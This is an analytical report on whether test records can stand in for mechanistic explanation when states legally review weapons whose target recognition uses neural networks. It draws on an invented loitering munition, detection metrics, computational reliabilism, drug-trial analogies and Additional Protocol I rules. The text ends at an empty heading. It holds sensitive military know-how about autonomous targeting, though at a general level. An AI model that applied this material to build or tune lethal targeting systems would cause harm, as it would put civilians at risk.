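# Statistical Test Evidence in Place of Explanation for Weapons That Use Machine Learning

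## Learned target recognition, weapon testing and weapon review

Automatic target recognition uses software to find military objects in sensor data and sort them into types, such as tank, armoured carrier or howitzer. Engineers once wrote the rules for this by hand. Most research systems now use neural networks, which are mathematical functions with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure sets the weights from labelled examples. Learned perception is the general term for recognition by a model that was trained in this way rather than given written rules.

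Before an army uses a weapon that depends on learned perception, testers measure how well it performs and lawyers examine whether its use would be lawful. Neither group can tell what the weapon's neural network responds to by inspecting it. Some argue that they don't need to, because a good test record across the conditions of use is enough. Critics doubt that test results are sufficient. The disagreement depends on details of training, scoring, testing and legal review, so this report describes those first.

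### An invented weapon

This example uses an invented loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. It searches a 10 km by 10 km area for 30 minutes. An infrared camera sends images to a neural network, and the munition attacks self-propelled howitzers (artillery guns mounted on armoured, usually tracked, vehicles) that the network recognises. Nobody confirms the target after launch.

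A hundred square kilometres of countryside near a front line will also hold trucks, tractors, wrecks, decoys and ambulances. A tractor has a hot engine and sometimes tracks. A burnt-out howitzer keeps much of its outline but has no military use left, and a decoy is built to resemble the real thing. Attacking any of these would be a mistaken engagement, meaning an attack on something other than the kind of target the weapon was set to attack. Nobody can list in advance everything the camera might pass over, and perception in such surroundings is called open-world perception.

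### How training works

A widely used public collection of infrared vehicle images for training target recognition comes from the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate. According to *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (2023), it covers ten targets at distances from 1 to 5 km: a pickup, an SUV, a towed gun and seven military vehicles, including the 2S3, a Soviet-designed self-propelled howitzer. It has no images of ambulances, tractors, wrecks or decoys.

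In *YOLOatr*, Safdar, Akram and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on four of these vehicles, using a procedure typical of the field. Each picture has a label giving the vehicle's type and a box around its position. The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are noise. For each batch of 32 pictures, the training program compares the network's boxes and vehicle types with the labels and computes the total error as a single number. It then works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, and makes those changes. The training went through the full set of pictures 100 times. The finished network has about 7.1 million weights and processes a picture in 4.5 milliseconds.

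The researchers used 70% of the pictures for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. Engineers use validation pictures to compare versions of a network while they are still developing it. They should not use test pictures for this, because those are meant to estimate how the network performs on pictures that did not influence its development.

### What a score means

A detector can go wrong in two ways. It can fail to report a target that is there, which is a missed target, or report a target where there is none, which is a false alarm. Two ratios keep track of them:

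recall = correct detections / (correct detections + missed targets)

precision = correct detections / (correct detections + false alarms)

If the hypothetical munition fails to detect a howitzer, the flight is wasted and the gun keeps firing. A false alarm can send the munition into a tractor. The network assigns a confidence value to each detection, and someone has to choose the threshold above which the weapon acts. Engineers can trade one error for the other by adjusting this threshold, since raising it reduces false alarms but increases missed targets.

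Research papers usually summarise all this in one figure, mean average precision. For each vehicle type, the evaluator lowers the threshold step by step, records precision at each level of recall, and averages the results. The score is the mean of these averages over all vehicle types. A detection counts as correct if it names the right vehicle type and its box overlaps the labelled box enough, commonly by at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A score of 99% therefore does not mean that the network gets 99 out of 100 vehicles right, or that a weapon has a 99% chance of striking the right target.

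The score also depends on the test pictures. Safdar and colleagues report a score of 99.6% on test pictures taken at the same distances as the training pictures, 1 to 2.5 km. At 3 km the same network scored 37.7%. Its recall was 0.44 and its precision 0.51, so it missed more than half of the vehicles and about half of its detections were wrong.

The higher figure also calls for caution, because the pictures in the Army collection are video frames, and neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Mital, Malzard and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI*, warn that having frames from one video in both the training and test sets can make results unrealistically high. They kept the sets apart by training on real pictures of vehicles seen roughly from the front and back and testing on pictures from the side. Their detector scored 90.0% with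 real training pictures alone, and up to 96.1% when they added computer-generated side views and adjusted them.

Some papers instead report accuracy, the share of pictures identified correctly. In *Deep Learning for End-to-End Automatic Target Recognition from Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2018), a network correctly identified 2,409 of 2,420 radar pictures, or 99.55%, including every picture of the 2S1, another self-propelled howitzer. The test usefully included a truck and a bulldozer among its ten types, but every picture showed one of those types, and the scoring rule always picked the likeliest of the ten. It would therefore have labelled an ambulance as one of them too. Test pictures can also closely resemble the training pictures. *Learning Efficient Representations for Enhanced Object Detection on Large-scene SAR Images* (2022) describes a split of the same radar collection in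 which the radar looks down at 17 degrees for training and 15 degrees for testing.

Precision can also mislead because it depends on the mix of objects the network sees. Suppose, for illustration, that the munition's network detects 90% of howitzers and raises a false alarm on one in 200 other vehicles. On a test set of 100 howitzers and 100 other vehicles, it would give 90 correct detections and half a false alarm on average, for a precision above 99%. Over a search area with 3 howitzers and 400 other vehicles, counting each vehicle once, it would give 2.7 correct detections and 2 false alarms on average. Precision would fall to 57%, even though the network's detection and false alarm rates are the same in both cases.

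A single score also gives every misclassification the same weight. With the first version of the computer-generated pictures, Mital and colleagues counted 57 cases in which their network misclassified the SUV as a BTR70, an armoured personnel carrier, and 66 in which it misclassified an anti-aircraft vehicle as a BTR70. With either error, a weapon set to attack BTR70s would attack the wrong target, but the victims of the first would probably be civilians.

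### Why the weights do not explain the output

The weights determine everything a network does, and engineers can print them out. One might expect the explanation to be in there somewhere. A toy model from Mital and colleagues helps to show why it is so hard to find. Take a classifier that tells vehicle type *k* from vehicle type *k′* using a fixed list of features, and let φᵢ stand for how strongly feature *i* is present in a picture. The score for type *k* is a weighted sum:

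score = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + … + wₙφₙ

In the toy model, training makes each weight proportional to the average of φᵢ over pictures of *k* minus its average over pictures of *k′*. If feature 3 is "hot engine at the rear", which is common in howitzers and rare in trucks, w₃ is large. Anyone could read such a model because every weight belongs to a named feature.

Nobody gives a real detector a list of features. Its first layers combine the brightness of neighbouring pixels, and later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones. Any features it uses emerge during training and have no names. Each weight's effect depends on thousands of others in earlier and later layers. An engineer could verify every multiplication in a seven-million-weight network and still not know whether it responds to the gun barrel, the warm engine deck or the dust behind the tracks.

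People who ask for an "explanation" of such a system may want quite different things. A mechanistic explanation describes which features and internal computations produce a model's outputs. For the munition, it might establish that certain groups of units respond to a long barrel above a tracked hull, that others respond to heat at the rear, and that the model outputs "howitzer" only when both groups respond. If correct and reasonably complete, the explanation would also cover images nobody has tested yet. No such explanation exists for the detectors described above.

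An after-the-fact account of one output is much easier to get. It is usually a saliency map, which marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a given answer. Mital and colleagues made their maps by replacing random parts of a picture with material from other pictures and running the network again. They repeated this with 1,000 different masks and calculated each region's average contribution. They then combined the maps of 50 pictures at a time to look for patterns. The rear of the SUV contributed heavily when the network identified it correctly, and the hot bonnet did when the network mistook it for a BTR70. At some viewing angles, the bonnet appears in about the same place as the BTR70's hot exhaust does at other angles.

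That explanation is plausible. When Mital and colleagues made the body and rear of their computer-generated SUVs more realistic and retrained the network, the number of confusions fell from 57 to 24. This is consistent with the explanation but doesn't prove it, because they had not changed the bonnet. The map shows only a location, so it remains unclear whether brightness, shape or texture at that spot was responsible. They suggest investigating this with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to recover a network's internal features.

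The third thing people call an explanation is a plain description of what the system does and when. One example is "The munition searches the square you enter, attacks vehicles that it classifies as self-propelled howitzers, and stops after 30 minutes." Another is a statement of the system's operating envelope, the conditions of terrain, weather, targets and countermeasures in which its makers claim it works. A commander needs this kind of description before anything else. It can be complete and accurate even if nobody knows how the network tells a howitzer from a tractor.

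### Testing and legal review

Test evidence is the record of how a system performed in live or simulated trials, which people use to predict how it will perform in use. Armed forces collect it in two main stages. In developmental testing, while engineers can still change the design, the manufacturer and the military programme office check whether the parts, and then the whole system, meet the specification. For the munition, this would include scores on held-out pictures, bench tests of the camera, and flights over a range with a parked howitzer on it. In operational testing, which comes later, ordinary soldiers use weapons close to the production standard on missions like those they would fly in war, preferably against people who are trying to hide. Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US military services carry out both kinds of testing, a research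 and engineering official oversees developmental testing, and a separate test director judges operational results.

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires legal review of new weapons. A state party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon must determine whether its use would, in some or all circumstances, violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds that state. The article does not prescribe a procedure for the review.

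More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, but Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to carry out reviews. The United States and Israel are not parties but review their weapons anyway, the United States expressly as a matter of policy. States organise reviews differently. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons*, written for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), found that four of the six states that had made their procedures available used a committee and two used a single official. The ICRC advises states to begin the review at the earliest possible stage and in any case to finish it before anyone uses the weapon. The United States reviews autonomous weapons that need senior approval twice, with a preliminary review before formal development and another review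 before fielding.

If the use of a weapon would be lawful only in some circumstances, the reviewer can attach conditions. For the munition, these might rule out search areas that contain a village or a field hospital. To set these conditions, the reviewer needs facts about performance, which Lawand says include the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates. The reviewer is normally a lawyer who did not run the trials. Buchan thinks reviewers don't need an engineer's training if they can understand how developers trained the system and what the test results mean. Lawyers disagree about whether good results are enough when nobody can explain them.

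## The argument that tested performance can replace explanation

Anyone who thinks that good test results are enough has to say what the results are supposed to show, and why they would hold outside the test range. Philosophers and military ethicists have defended different parts of that case. Put together, their claims form an argument with four premises:

P1. What law and military assurance need to know about a weapon is what it will do in its conditions of use.

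P2. The weapon's performance in enough trials from those conditions is good grounds for predicting what it will do.

P3. Testers can describe those conditions and sample them.

P4. Armed forces can keep the weapon's use within those conditions, and can keep the weapon in the state in which testers tried it.

Conclusion: neither a legal reviewer nor a commander needs a mechanistic explanation of the weapon's neural network.

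Military assurance is the work of satisfying an armed force, before it fields a weapon, that the weapon will perform safely and as intended. Defenders of the argument claim only that a state can responsibly field a weapon without an explanation of how it works. Engineers may still find such explanations useful.

Some arithmetic shows why the argument needs all four premises. Divide the munition's future missions into kinds, such as open farmland in summer or the edge of a village at night. Let wᵢ be the share of missions that are of kind *i*, and fᵢ the chance that a mission of that kind ends in a mistaken engagement. Then:

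overall chance of a mistaken engagement = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ

According to P1, numbers like these are what a reviewer needs. P2 lets testers estimate each f from trials. Under P3, the list of kinds leaves out nothing important, and testers can stage trials of each kind. Under P4, commanders keep to the missions planners assumed, and nobody changes the f's by altering the software.

Suppose trials put the chance of a mistaken engagement at 1% over farmland and 10% near villages. If 95% of missions are over farmland and the rest are near villages, the overall chance is 1.45%. If commanders start sending half of the missions near villages, the overall chance rises to 5.5%, although the weapon hasn't changed. If one mission in 20 is of a kind that nobody tested, those missions could contribute anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall chance.

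### What soldiers need to know

Wood (2024) defends P1 directly in *Explainable AI in the military domain*. For decades, armed forces have used weapons that select their own targets, including missiles that home in on enemy radar and guns that defend ships against incoming missiles. Wood argues that soldiers don't need to know why such a weapon reacts as it does, as long as they can predict when it will work and when it won't. Weapons training teaches them to make these predictions without training them as programmers or repair technicians.

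The claim is easy to accept for those older weapons because they follow simple rules. Wood extends it to opaque systems with the example of a drone that maps a network of tunnels. Nobody can know in advance what the drone will do, because nobody knows what is in the tunnels, but the same is true of a soldier sent to do the job. The useful question is how the drone will respond to what it meets. Wood expects extensive training and testing to make opaque systems generally predictable, though still capable of surprises.

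Wood then argues that for a weapon like the munition, an explanation would add nothing during the flight, because nobody is there to read it. Before launch, it would have to cover every angle, temperature and light in which the weapon might meet an object, so it would be either too long to use or incomplete. If a person does supervise the weapon, a poor explanation can mislead them. He recalls a picture of a dog for which the heat map supporting "Siberian husky" looked almost the same as the one supporting "transverse flute". He concludes that explanations mainly help designers, and engineers who have to find out why a system went wrong.

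Legal reviewers don't fit either side of this division because they neither build the weapon nor launch it, and they may begin work while engineers can still correct the design. In objecting to explanations before launch, Wood also assumes that they would be lists of possible encounters. A mechanistic explanation could be much shorter. A reviewer who read the single sentence "The network responds to heat at the rear of a tracked hull" would know that tractors were a risk even if nobody had tested one.

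In *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Salmanowitz (2018) expected explanations to reveal the limits of a weapon's ability to tell civilians from combatants. In simulated trials, operators could see which cues the system had picked up and how it handled unfamiliar things. She wrote when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was about to assess the first phase of a programme to make AI systems explain themselves.

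She valued explanations in large part because they would help people predict what a weapon would do. To that extent, her case is compatible with P1. Someone can agree that performance is what counts and still want to know the mechanism, if they doubt that trials alone predict performance well enough. That person disagrees with P2 or P3.

*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* challenges the view that users gain little from explanations. It argues that even approximate explanations can improve users' working understanding of an opaque system and make teams of doctors and AI more accurate. Nobody works with the munition in flight, so any such benefit would have to come earlier, when a commander decides where to send it.

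### Trusting a process that nobody can follow

P2 has a philosophical defence called computational reliabilism, which began as a theory about computer simulations. The philosopher Paul Humphreys had called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that bear on whether its result is right. A large simulation has too many steps for anyone to check. If people could trust a result only after checking the steps, nobody could trust the result of a large simulation.

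Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, drop the requirement to check the steps. They build on the work of Alvin Goldman, who proposed in 1979 that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Goldman's illustration is an espresso machine. If a reliable machine makes a good cup today, tomorrow's cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from an unreliable machine is luck. Durán and Formanek's version for simulations is roughly this:

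If person S believes statement p because of the results of simulation m, and m is reliable, then S's belief in p is justified.

They also express the idea as a comparison of probabilities:

P(next results are trustworthy, given a reliable process) > P(next results are trustworthy, given that earlier good results were luck)

This inequality is true but weak, because it gives a reason to prefer the reliable process without showing how often that process will fail.

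Nobody has to follow the steps of m, but someone does have to give reasons for calling it reliable. Durán and Formanek list four sources of such reasons:

1. Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program correctly solves the equations it is supposed to solve, and validation compares its results with measurements of the real world.
2. Robustness analysis, which checks whether different models of the same thing give the same result.
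3. A history of successes and failures with similar methods.
4. Expert knowledge, which they consider a rather weak source on its own.

They also want reasons for trusting these methods, and they admit that they can't say where this chain of reasons ends.

For the munition, the argument would rely mostly on validation, because flight trials compare what the network reports with what is on the ground. Verification could confirm that the software runs the network correctly, but not that the network recognises howitzers, because no equation defines what a howitzer looks like in infrared. Validation also involves extrapolating from the measured cases to the conditions of intended use, and the theory sets no limit on how far that extrapolation can go. Durán and Formanek expect a reliable process to stay reliable in a similar situation, other things being equal. Whether a battlefield is similar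 to a test range is a question for P3.

Durán has since extended the theory from simulations to algorithms in general. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply it to medical AI and use it to argue against people who demand transparency. Transparency usually means running a second program that shows how the first one works. But users then have to trust the second program, which may be just as opaque and may leave out variables that matter.

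Durán and Jongsma make two concessions that matter for weapons. They call transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing that an algorithm is reliable, which seems to conflict with the conclusion of the four-premise argument. They also deny that trust in a result is enough to justify acting on it. Suppose an algorithm correctly reports that a premature baby has a raised risk of sepsis. One doctor gives antibiotics at once, while another waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both accept the result, but deciding whether to treat or wait takes further judgement, so Durán and Jongsma want a person to deliberate before acting on the output.

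The munition allows no deliberation after launch. A defender can answer that the commander deliberates beforehand, as an artillery officer does before firing. Wood's *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* makes a similar comparison. Troops who shell an enemy trench make no new judgements between shells, so arguably none are needed for a weapon confined to the same trench for a short time. The comparison works because everything in the trench is military. Over a hundred square kilometres of countryside, the commander can't see the vehicles the munition passes and has to rely on the test results for every one.

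### Drugs that worked before anyone knew why

A more familiar defence of P2 comes from medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still not certain why it works. The argument is that if patients can rely on such drugs because of their results, people should be able to rely on an opaque model for the same reason.

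The philosophers who develop this argument accept explanation in some fields. Structural engineers know enough about loads and materials to calculate whether a bridge will stand, so their explanations deserve trust. Knowledge of disease is much less complete. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval, and half of those that reach phase III, the large trials late in development, fail there.

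Plausible theories have also hurt people. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as they could from cancer patients, on the theory that this would stop the cancer returning, until clinical trials showed the theory to be false. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because more of those people were getting cancer and dying than in the comparison group. These philosophers conclude that where causes are poorly understood, careful testing is a better guide than explanation. If they are right, choosing a less accurate model because people can understand it would lead to avoidable deaths.

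Critics often answer with the case of a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia. It rated patients with asthma as low risk. These patients did die less often, but only because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the ratings to decide who needed care could have turned away those who needed it most. Critics conclude that someone has to look inside the model. Defenders reply that the ratings were correct for patients who received the usual treatment, and that the mistake would be to use them for a different decision. They propose stating exactly which decision a model supports, testing it on that decision and restricting it to that use.

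As part of that remedy, the same defenders want tests on data from varied settings, a search for the conditions in which accuracy breaks down, prospective trials against existing practice, and checks after deployment. A high score on held-out pictures would not be enough for them. They accept P2 only where people have also done the work that P3 and P4 describe.

Engineers can calculate how the munition's wings and warhead will behave, as they can for a bridge. Its recognition of howitzers is more like aspirin, which doctors used for decades because they knew it worked, although they could not explain how.

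### What a drug trial has that a weapon test lacks

The way researchers run drug trials lets them predict a drug's effects without knowing how it works, so the comparison holds only to the extent that weapon testers can run their tests the same way.

Researchers testing a drug recruit people who have the disease it treats. These people are rarely a random sample, and the patients a doctor sees often differ from them in age or other illnesses, so doctors still have to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. But many of the people who might take the drug already exist, and researchers can recruit from among them. Testers of a munition cannot sample future battles, so they fly it where they have a range, permission to fly and vehicles to park there. From fifty flights over one range, they can learn a lot about how the munition performs there, but much less about how it would perform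 in a winter war in another country.

Researchers also assign treatments at random, so that the groups differ on average only in what they receive. If the group given the drug then does better by more than chance would explain, the drug is the cause, even if nobody knows how it works. Weapon testers rarely need randomisation to establish cause, because if the munition dives into a tractor, the cause of the explosion is obvious. They could still use it to compare the munition with a remotely piloted drone, by sending both over the same search areas in random order. That would show which made fewer mistakes on the range, but it wouldn't make the test conditions any closer to those on a battlefield.

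Trial staff follow patients after treatment, and doctors can report side effects once the drug is on sale. The munition, however, destroys itself and much of the evidence, often on ground that the enemy holds. If it hits a burnt-out wreck, the side that fired it may record the wreck as a destroyed howitzer. If it passes over a working howitzer without recognising it, there may be no record.

An enemy can deliberately adapt as soon as it learns something about how the munition picks its targets, whereas most diseases don't change in response to a drug. Bacteria can, however, become resistant to a drug that passed its trials.

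The medical analogy therefore supports P2, the step from good trials to a prediction about similar cases. It does not support P3, because war, unlike medicine, has no population to sample from.

Defenders reply that every practical field relies on extrapolation. Surgeons operate on patients unlike any in a trial, airlines fly new aircraft through weather that test pilots never flew in, and armies fire shells into kinds of ground that no test range has. They argue that no weapon could pass if the law required testing on a random sample of future battles.

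That is right, so P3 has to require something less than random sampling. Testers need to cover the conditions that affect performance, which means they need to know what those conditions are. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that jams more often in a swamp than in a forest, and more often still in a sandy desert. Testers know to include a desert because they know what sand does to a rifle. Aircraft makers likewise use physical models to extrapolate. Surgery is a better precedent for the defender, since surgeons often work without a good theory, but a surgeon watches the patient and can stop. Testers of the munition's network don't know whether snow, dust or the angle of the sun will make it perform worse.

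### Reliable in whose hands

Another objection comes from Schmidt and Blatt (2026), who accept much of computational reliabilism. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, they argue that Durán and Formanek apply the word "reliable" to the wrong thing. A belief based on a computer's output depends on the person who reads the output as well as on the computer.

Their example is a robot that a police officer might send into a suspected bomb laboratory. If the screen shows "door, 100%", a novice may be certain it is a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The robot also draws a radiation map, which its designers made for radiation from solid objects. An officer who doesn't know this could misread a room contaminated in some other way. The same output can therefore be part of a reliable process for one person and an unreliable one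 for another.

Durán and Jongsma had already noted that the reliability of Watson for Oncology, a system that recommends cancer treatments, differed between a hospital in New York and one in Copenhagen. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* applies this point to weapons, arguing that a weapon's reliability should be judged for a given task and a given user. For example, a rifle used in the desert jams less often than expected when a trained marine keeps sand out of it.

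Wood also cites the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. He blames failures in how the crew worked with the ship's combat system and with other units, and says a more explainable system would not have addressed them.

This also applies to the munition. It has no user once it is in the air, but before launch a commander forms a belief that the search area contains nothing the munition is likely to mistake for a howitzer. That belief depends on maps, intelligence reports and the test record. Schmidt and Blatt allow that it might make sense to assess the machine alone when it makes decisions without human involvement, but testing the munition alone leaves out the commander's part. This happens if every trial starts with the munition already over an area that experts chose. A better operational test would let ordinary officers choose the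 areas with the help of the manual, and would count the mistakes that follow.

Schmidt and Blatt also point out that computational reliabilism has no threshold for calling a process reliable. They think the threshold should rise with the stakes. Someone who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays can rely on that memory if a late deposit means a small fine, but should check the opening hours if a late deposit would be disastrous. What counts as "enough" in P2 therefore depends on the stakes. An army could reasonably accept weaker evidence about how often the munition misses howitzers than about how often it hits ambulances.

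Most users can't assess a system's reliability themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it for them. Certifiers would need to know the main design choices, how the parts work together, what problems the developers expect and what they have done about them. A weapon reviewer is in much the same position as a certifier. This information is far less than a mechanistic explanation but more than a test record.

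If reliability depends on the user as well as the weapon, blame for the weapon's mistakes can also shift to the user. A missile that homes in on the strongest radio source in its field of view can't tell a military radar from a civilian transmitter. If someone fires it where both are operating and it hits the civilian one, *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* treats this as predictable misbehaviour and the user's fault. That seems fair because anyone can state the missile's rule in a sentence, whereas the munition's network follows a rule that nobody can state. If trials have shown that the munition attacks tractors, a commander can keep it away from farms, but can't guard against mistakes that nobody knows it will make.

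Wood compares people who use opaque weapons to dog handlers, who can predict their own dog better than an animal psychologist could because they have spent so long with it. Each munition flies only once, so its crew would have to gain that familiarity from identical copies, in training flights or simulators. What they learned would apply only while the copies stayed identical.

### Which premise each difficulty attacks

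Wood grants that training can't include every scene a weapon will meet, which counts against a strict reading of P3. He also limits his argument to systems that don't keep learning while in use, which assumes part of P4. For further concerns about testing, he refers readers to a 2018 report by Haugh, Sparrow and Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research organisation that advises the Pentagon. The main difficulties with the premises are as follows.

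| Difficulty | Premise | How it affects the argument |
|---|---|---|
| The law may require reviewers to understand why a weapon gets its results | P1 | Even an accurate prediction would not be enough |
| Nobody can list everything the camera will meet | P3 | Testers can't sample conditions they haven't thought of |
| Rare failures take a great many trials to detect | P2 | "Enough" trials may be more than anyone can run; simulation can add trials, but only of conditions that its makers included, so it depends on P3 |
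| A network may use a shortcut, a feature that gives the right answer in the training and test data but not in general | P2 | Two networks with the same score may behave differently in use |
| Conditions in use may differ from those in the tests, which engineers call distribution shift | P3 and P4 | Results from the range may not carry over, and commanders may not notice that they have left the tested conditions |
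| The enemy chooses much of what the sensor sees | P3 and P4 | The enemy can look for conditions that testers missed and create them |
| Software updates and new uses change the weapon or its missions | P4 | The test record may describe an older version or a different job |

Better testing could reduce most of these difficulties, but it could not correct a flaw in P1. If the law requires reasons as well as predictions, the argument fails no matter how well the munition performs.

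## What the law of armed conflict asks a reviewer to know

The rules that matter most for the munition are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that does not mention machine learning. Most of them also bind states outside the treaty as customary law, which develops from what states do because they consider themselves legally bound. Applying each rule requires some fact about the weapon or the attack, so P1 depends on what those facts are and whether trials can establish them.

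### The facts behind the rules

Distinction is the duty to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to attack only the military ones. An object is a military objective if its nature, location, purpose or use contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at the time. A reviewer of the munition first needs to know how often the network mistakes other things for howitzers. A trial can measure this for the objects testers put on the range. Counts of specific mistakes, such as SUVs identified as armoured carriers, are much more useful for applying the rule than a mean average precision.

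An object can also change its legal status without changing its appearance. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian use before the strike. The ICRC would therefore restrict autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, military radars and warships. A howitzer is military by nature, so the munition is one of the easier cases, but a crew may be trying to surrender beside their gun. A commander cannot learn from trials or from an explanation of the network whether that will happen on a given day.

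The ban on indiscriminate attacks covers weapons that their users can't direct at a specific military objective, or whose effects they can't limit as the Protocol requires. A common example is the V-2, the German rocket of the Second World War, which could hit a city but not a chosen building in it. Both conditions concern what the weapon does, and range tests can establish the munition's blast radius and how close it lands to the object it dives at. It is harder to establish whether anyone "directs" it at a specific objective, because the commander chooses a search area and a type of target, and the network selects the vehicle. If the network dependably picks out howitzers in the areas where the army means to use it, a reviewer could reasonably conclude that the commander is directing the munition at howitzers; if it doesn't, the commander is in effect firing at anything warm that has tracks.

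A weapon can pass this test and still be wrong for a particular attack. If the munition works well over empty desert, it is not indiscriminate by nature, but a commander who sends it over a farming district at harvest time may be making an indiscriminate attack. A reviewer therefore needs results broken down by place and conditions.

Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Trials can help assess proportionality by measuring the damage the warhead does at various distances and estimating the chance that the munition dives at the wrong object. The number of civilians in the area has to come from intelligence. The military advantage of destroying one howitzer that day cannot be settled by measurement, so someone has to judge it.

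The words "expected" and "anticipated" matter for P1. In the Galić case in 2003, the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked what a reasonably well-informed person, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. A test record is such information. The standard does not specify whether the expectation must rest on a theory of how the weapon works or on experience of how it behaves.

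As precautions, people who plan an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. Choosing means and methods requires comparing the munition with the other weapons available, and side-by-side trials with a remotely piloted drone would help. The duty to cancel is a problem for the munition whatever its test scores, because nobody confirms its target after launch.

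Verification raises the hardest question. Sari (2026) divides it into four parts: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the object's legal status, and identifying the individual target. On this account, the duty applies to the actual person or object selected, but the commander may launch the munition before anyone has seen the vehicle it will select. The test record helps with assessing reliability, but it describes howitzers and tractors in general. A mechanistic explanation would be just as general. If Sari is right, the difficulty comes from launching without a known target, and replacing test evidence with an explanation wouldn't remove it.

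People do make some of the identification decisions in advance. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* lists choosing the criteria for a category of targets, building the profile the system will match against, and setting the detection threshold, which is the level of confidence a match must reach. Setting the threshold is partly a legal decision, because a lower one finds more guns but puts more tractors at risk. Testers can measure the errors at each setting, and whoever chooses the setting needs those measurements.

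### Normal use and the missing number

A review under Article 36 concerns the weapon's normal or expected use, as Lawand's guide explains. The state doesn't have to foresee every possible misuse, because soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This helps the defender of P1, since it limits what the reviewer has to predict. But the army must also say what normal use will be. If it expects to fire the munition near villages, good results from open farmland don't show whether that use would be lawful.

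The Protocol sets no acceptable error rate, although other weapons law does set limits on failure. The 1996 landmine rules under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular types of weapon, cover anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or by artillery. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. With a back-up feature that disables them, no more than one in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days. States can therefore write a failure rate into a treaty, but they have not written one for target recognition.

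A single number would be hard to choose, because the same network can be far more dangerous in one place than in another. The network in the earlier example detects 90% of howitzers and raises a false alarm on one in 200 other vehicles. Suppose the munition passes over vehicles in random order and dives at the first thing the network detects. If the search area held 3 howitzers and 400 other vehicles, the munition would attack the wrong thing on nearly 40% of missions. With only 20 other vehicles, it would do so on about 3%. A treaty limit on the network's false alarm rate would not reflect this difference. A limit on mistaken engagements per mission would, but the army could apply it only if it could estimate how many other vehicles were there.

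The law sets no numerical limit on error, so the reviewer has to decide how much is too much, and needs an estimate of the error to do so. A lawyer choosing whether to approve the weapon, reject it or keep it away from villages needs to know how often it fails near villages and how uncertain that estimate is.

### Whether opacity itself can break the law

Kwik and van Engers (2021) make the best-known case against P1 in *Algorithmic Fog of War*. They accept that the law of armed conflict does not regulate opaque AI directly, but argue that opacity takes away people's ability to foresee what a system will do and to explain what it has done, both of which they need in order to comply with the law. They reason that armed forces want to automate difficult tasks in changeable, unstructured surroundings, and that engineers turn to more opaque models for such tasks. The least understandable models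 therefore tend to be used where their behaviour is hardest to foresee.

They follow the consequences through development, before deployment and after it. They conclude that using fully opaque AI could violate international law, and they urge states to build in interpretability during development. The conclusion covers only fully opaque systems, and it depends on opacity actually preventing someone from meeting a legal requirement.

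A reviewer who can't foresee how the munition will behave can't say where its use would be unlawful. A commander with the same problem can't estimate the expected civilian harm, as proportionality requires, or judge which precautions would help. If the munition hits an ambulance, investigators may not be able to tell whether the cause was a fault in the network, a poor choice of search area or bad luck.

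A defender of P1 can accept nearly all of this and reply that testing can make effects foreseeable. The rules that apply before launch concern effects, which people routinely predict from experience. If the munition has flown hundreds of trials over farmland and seldom attacked a tractor, a commander has grounds to expect the same over similar farmland. The munition's effects under those conditions are then foreseeable to some degree, even though the network remains opaque.

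Critics can object that the law judges each attack in the circumstances of the time, and an average over many missions may be a poor guide to any one of them. If the network fails mainly when low sun warms one side of a vehicle, a commander who knows only the average will be too cautious at noon and too confident at dusk. Defenders can respond by reporting results separately for different kinds of mission, but that works only if testers know which differences matter. The dispute is then about P3 rather than P1. Kwik and van Engers's objection is strongest there, as a claim that opacity leaves testers unsure what to vary.

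P1 is harder to defend for the period after deployment. States have to suppress violations, and commanders who learn of one have to respond to it. Legal responsibility for a strike usually depends on what people did and knew, which investigators can establish from orders, manuals and the test record. But the army also has to decide whether to keep using the munition. Investigators could run stored images through the network again and vary them until the mistake disappeared, which would be further testing. If the images were lost with the munition, investigators might have little evidence to work with. Even then, the law requires an effective response without specifying a mechanistic explanation, though knowing the cause would make that response easier.

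### What lawyers and engineers need from each other

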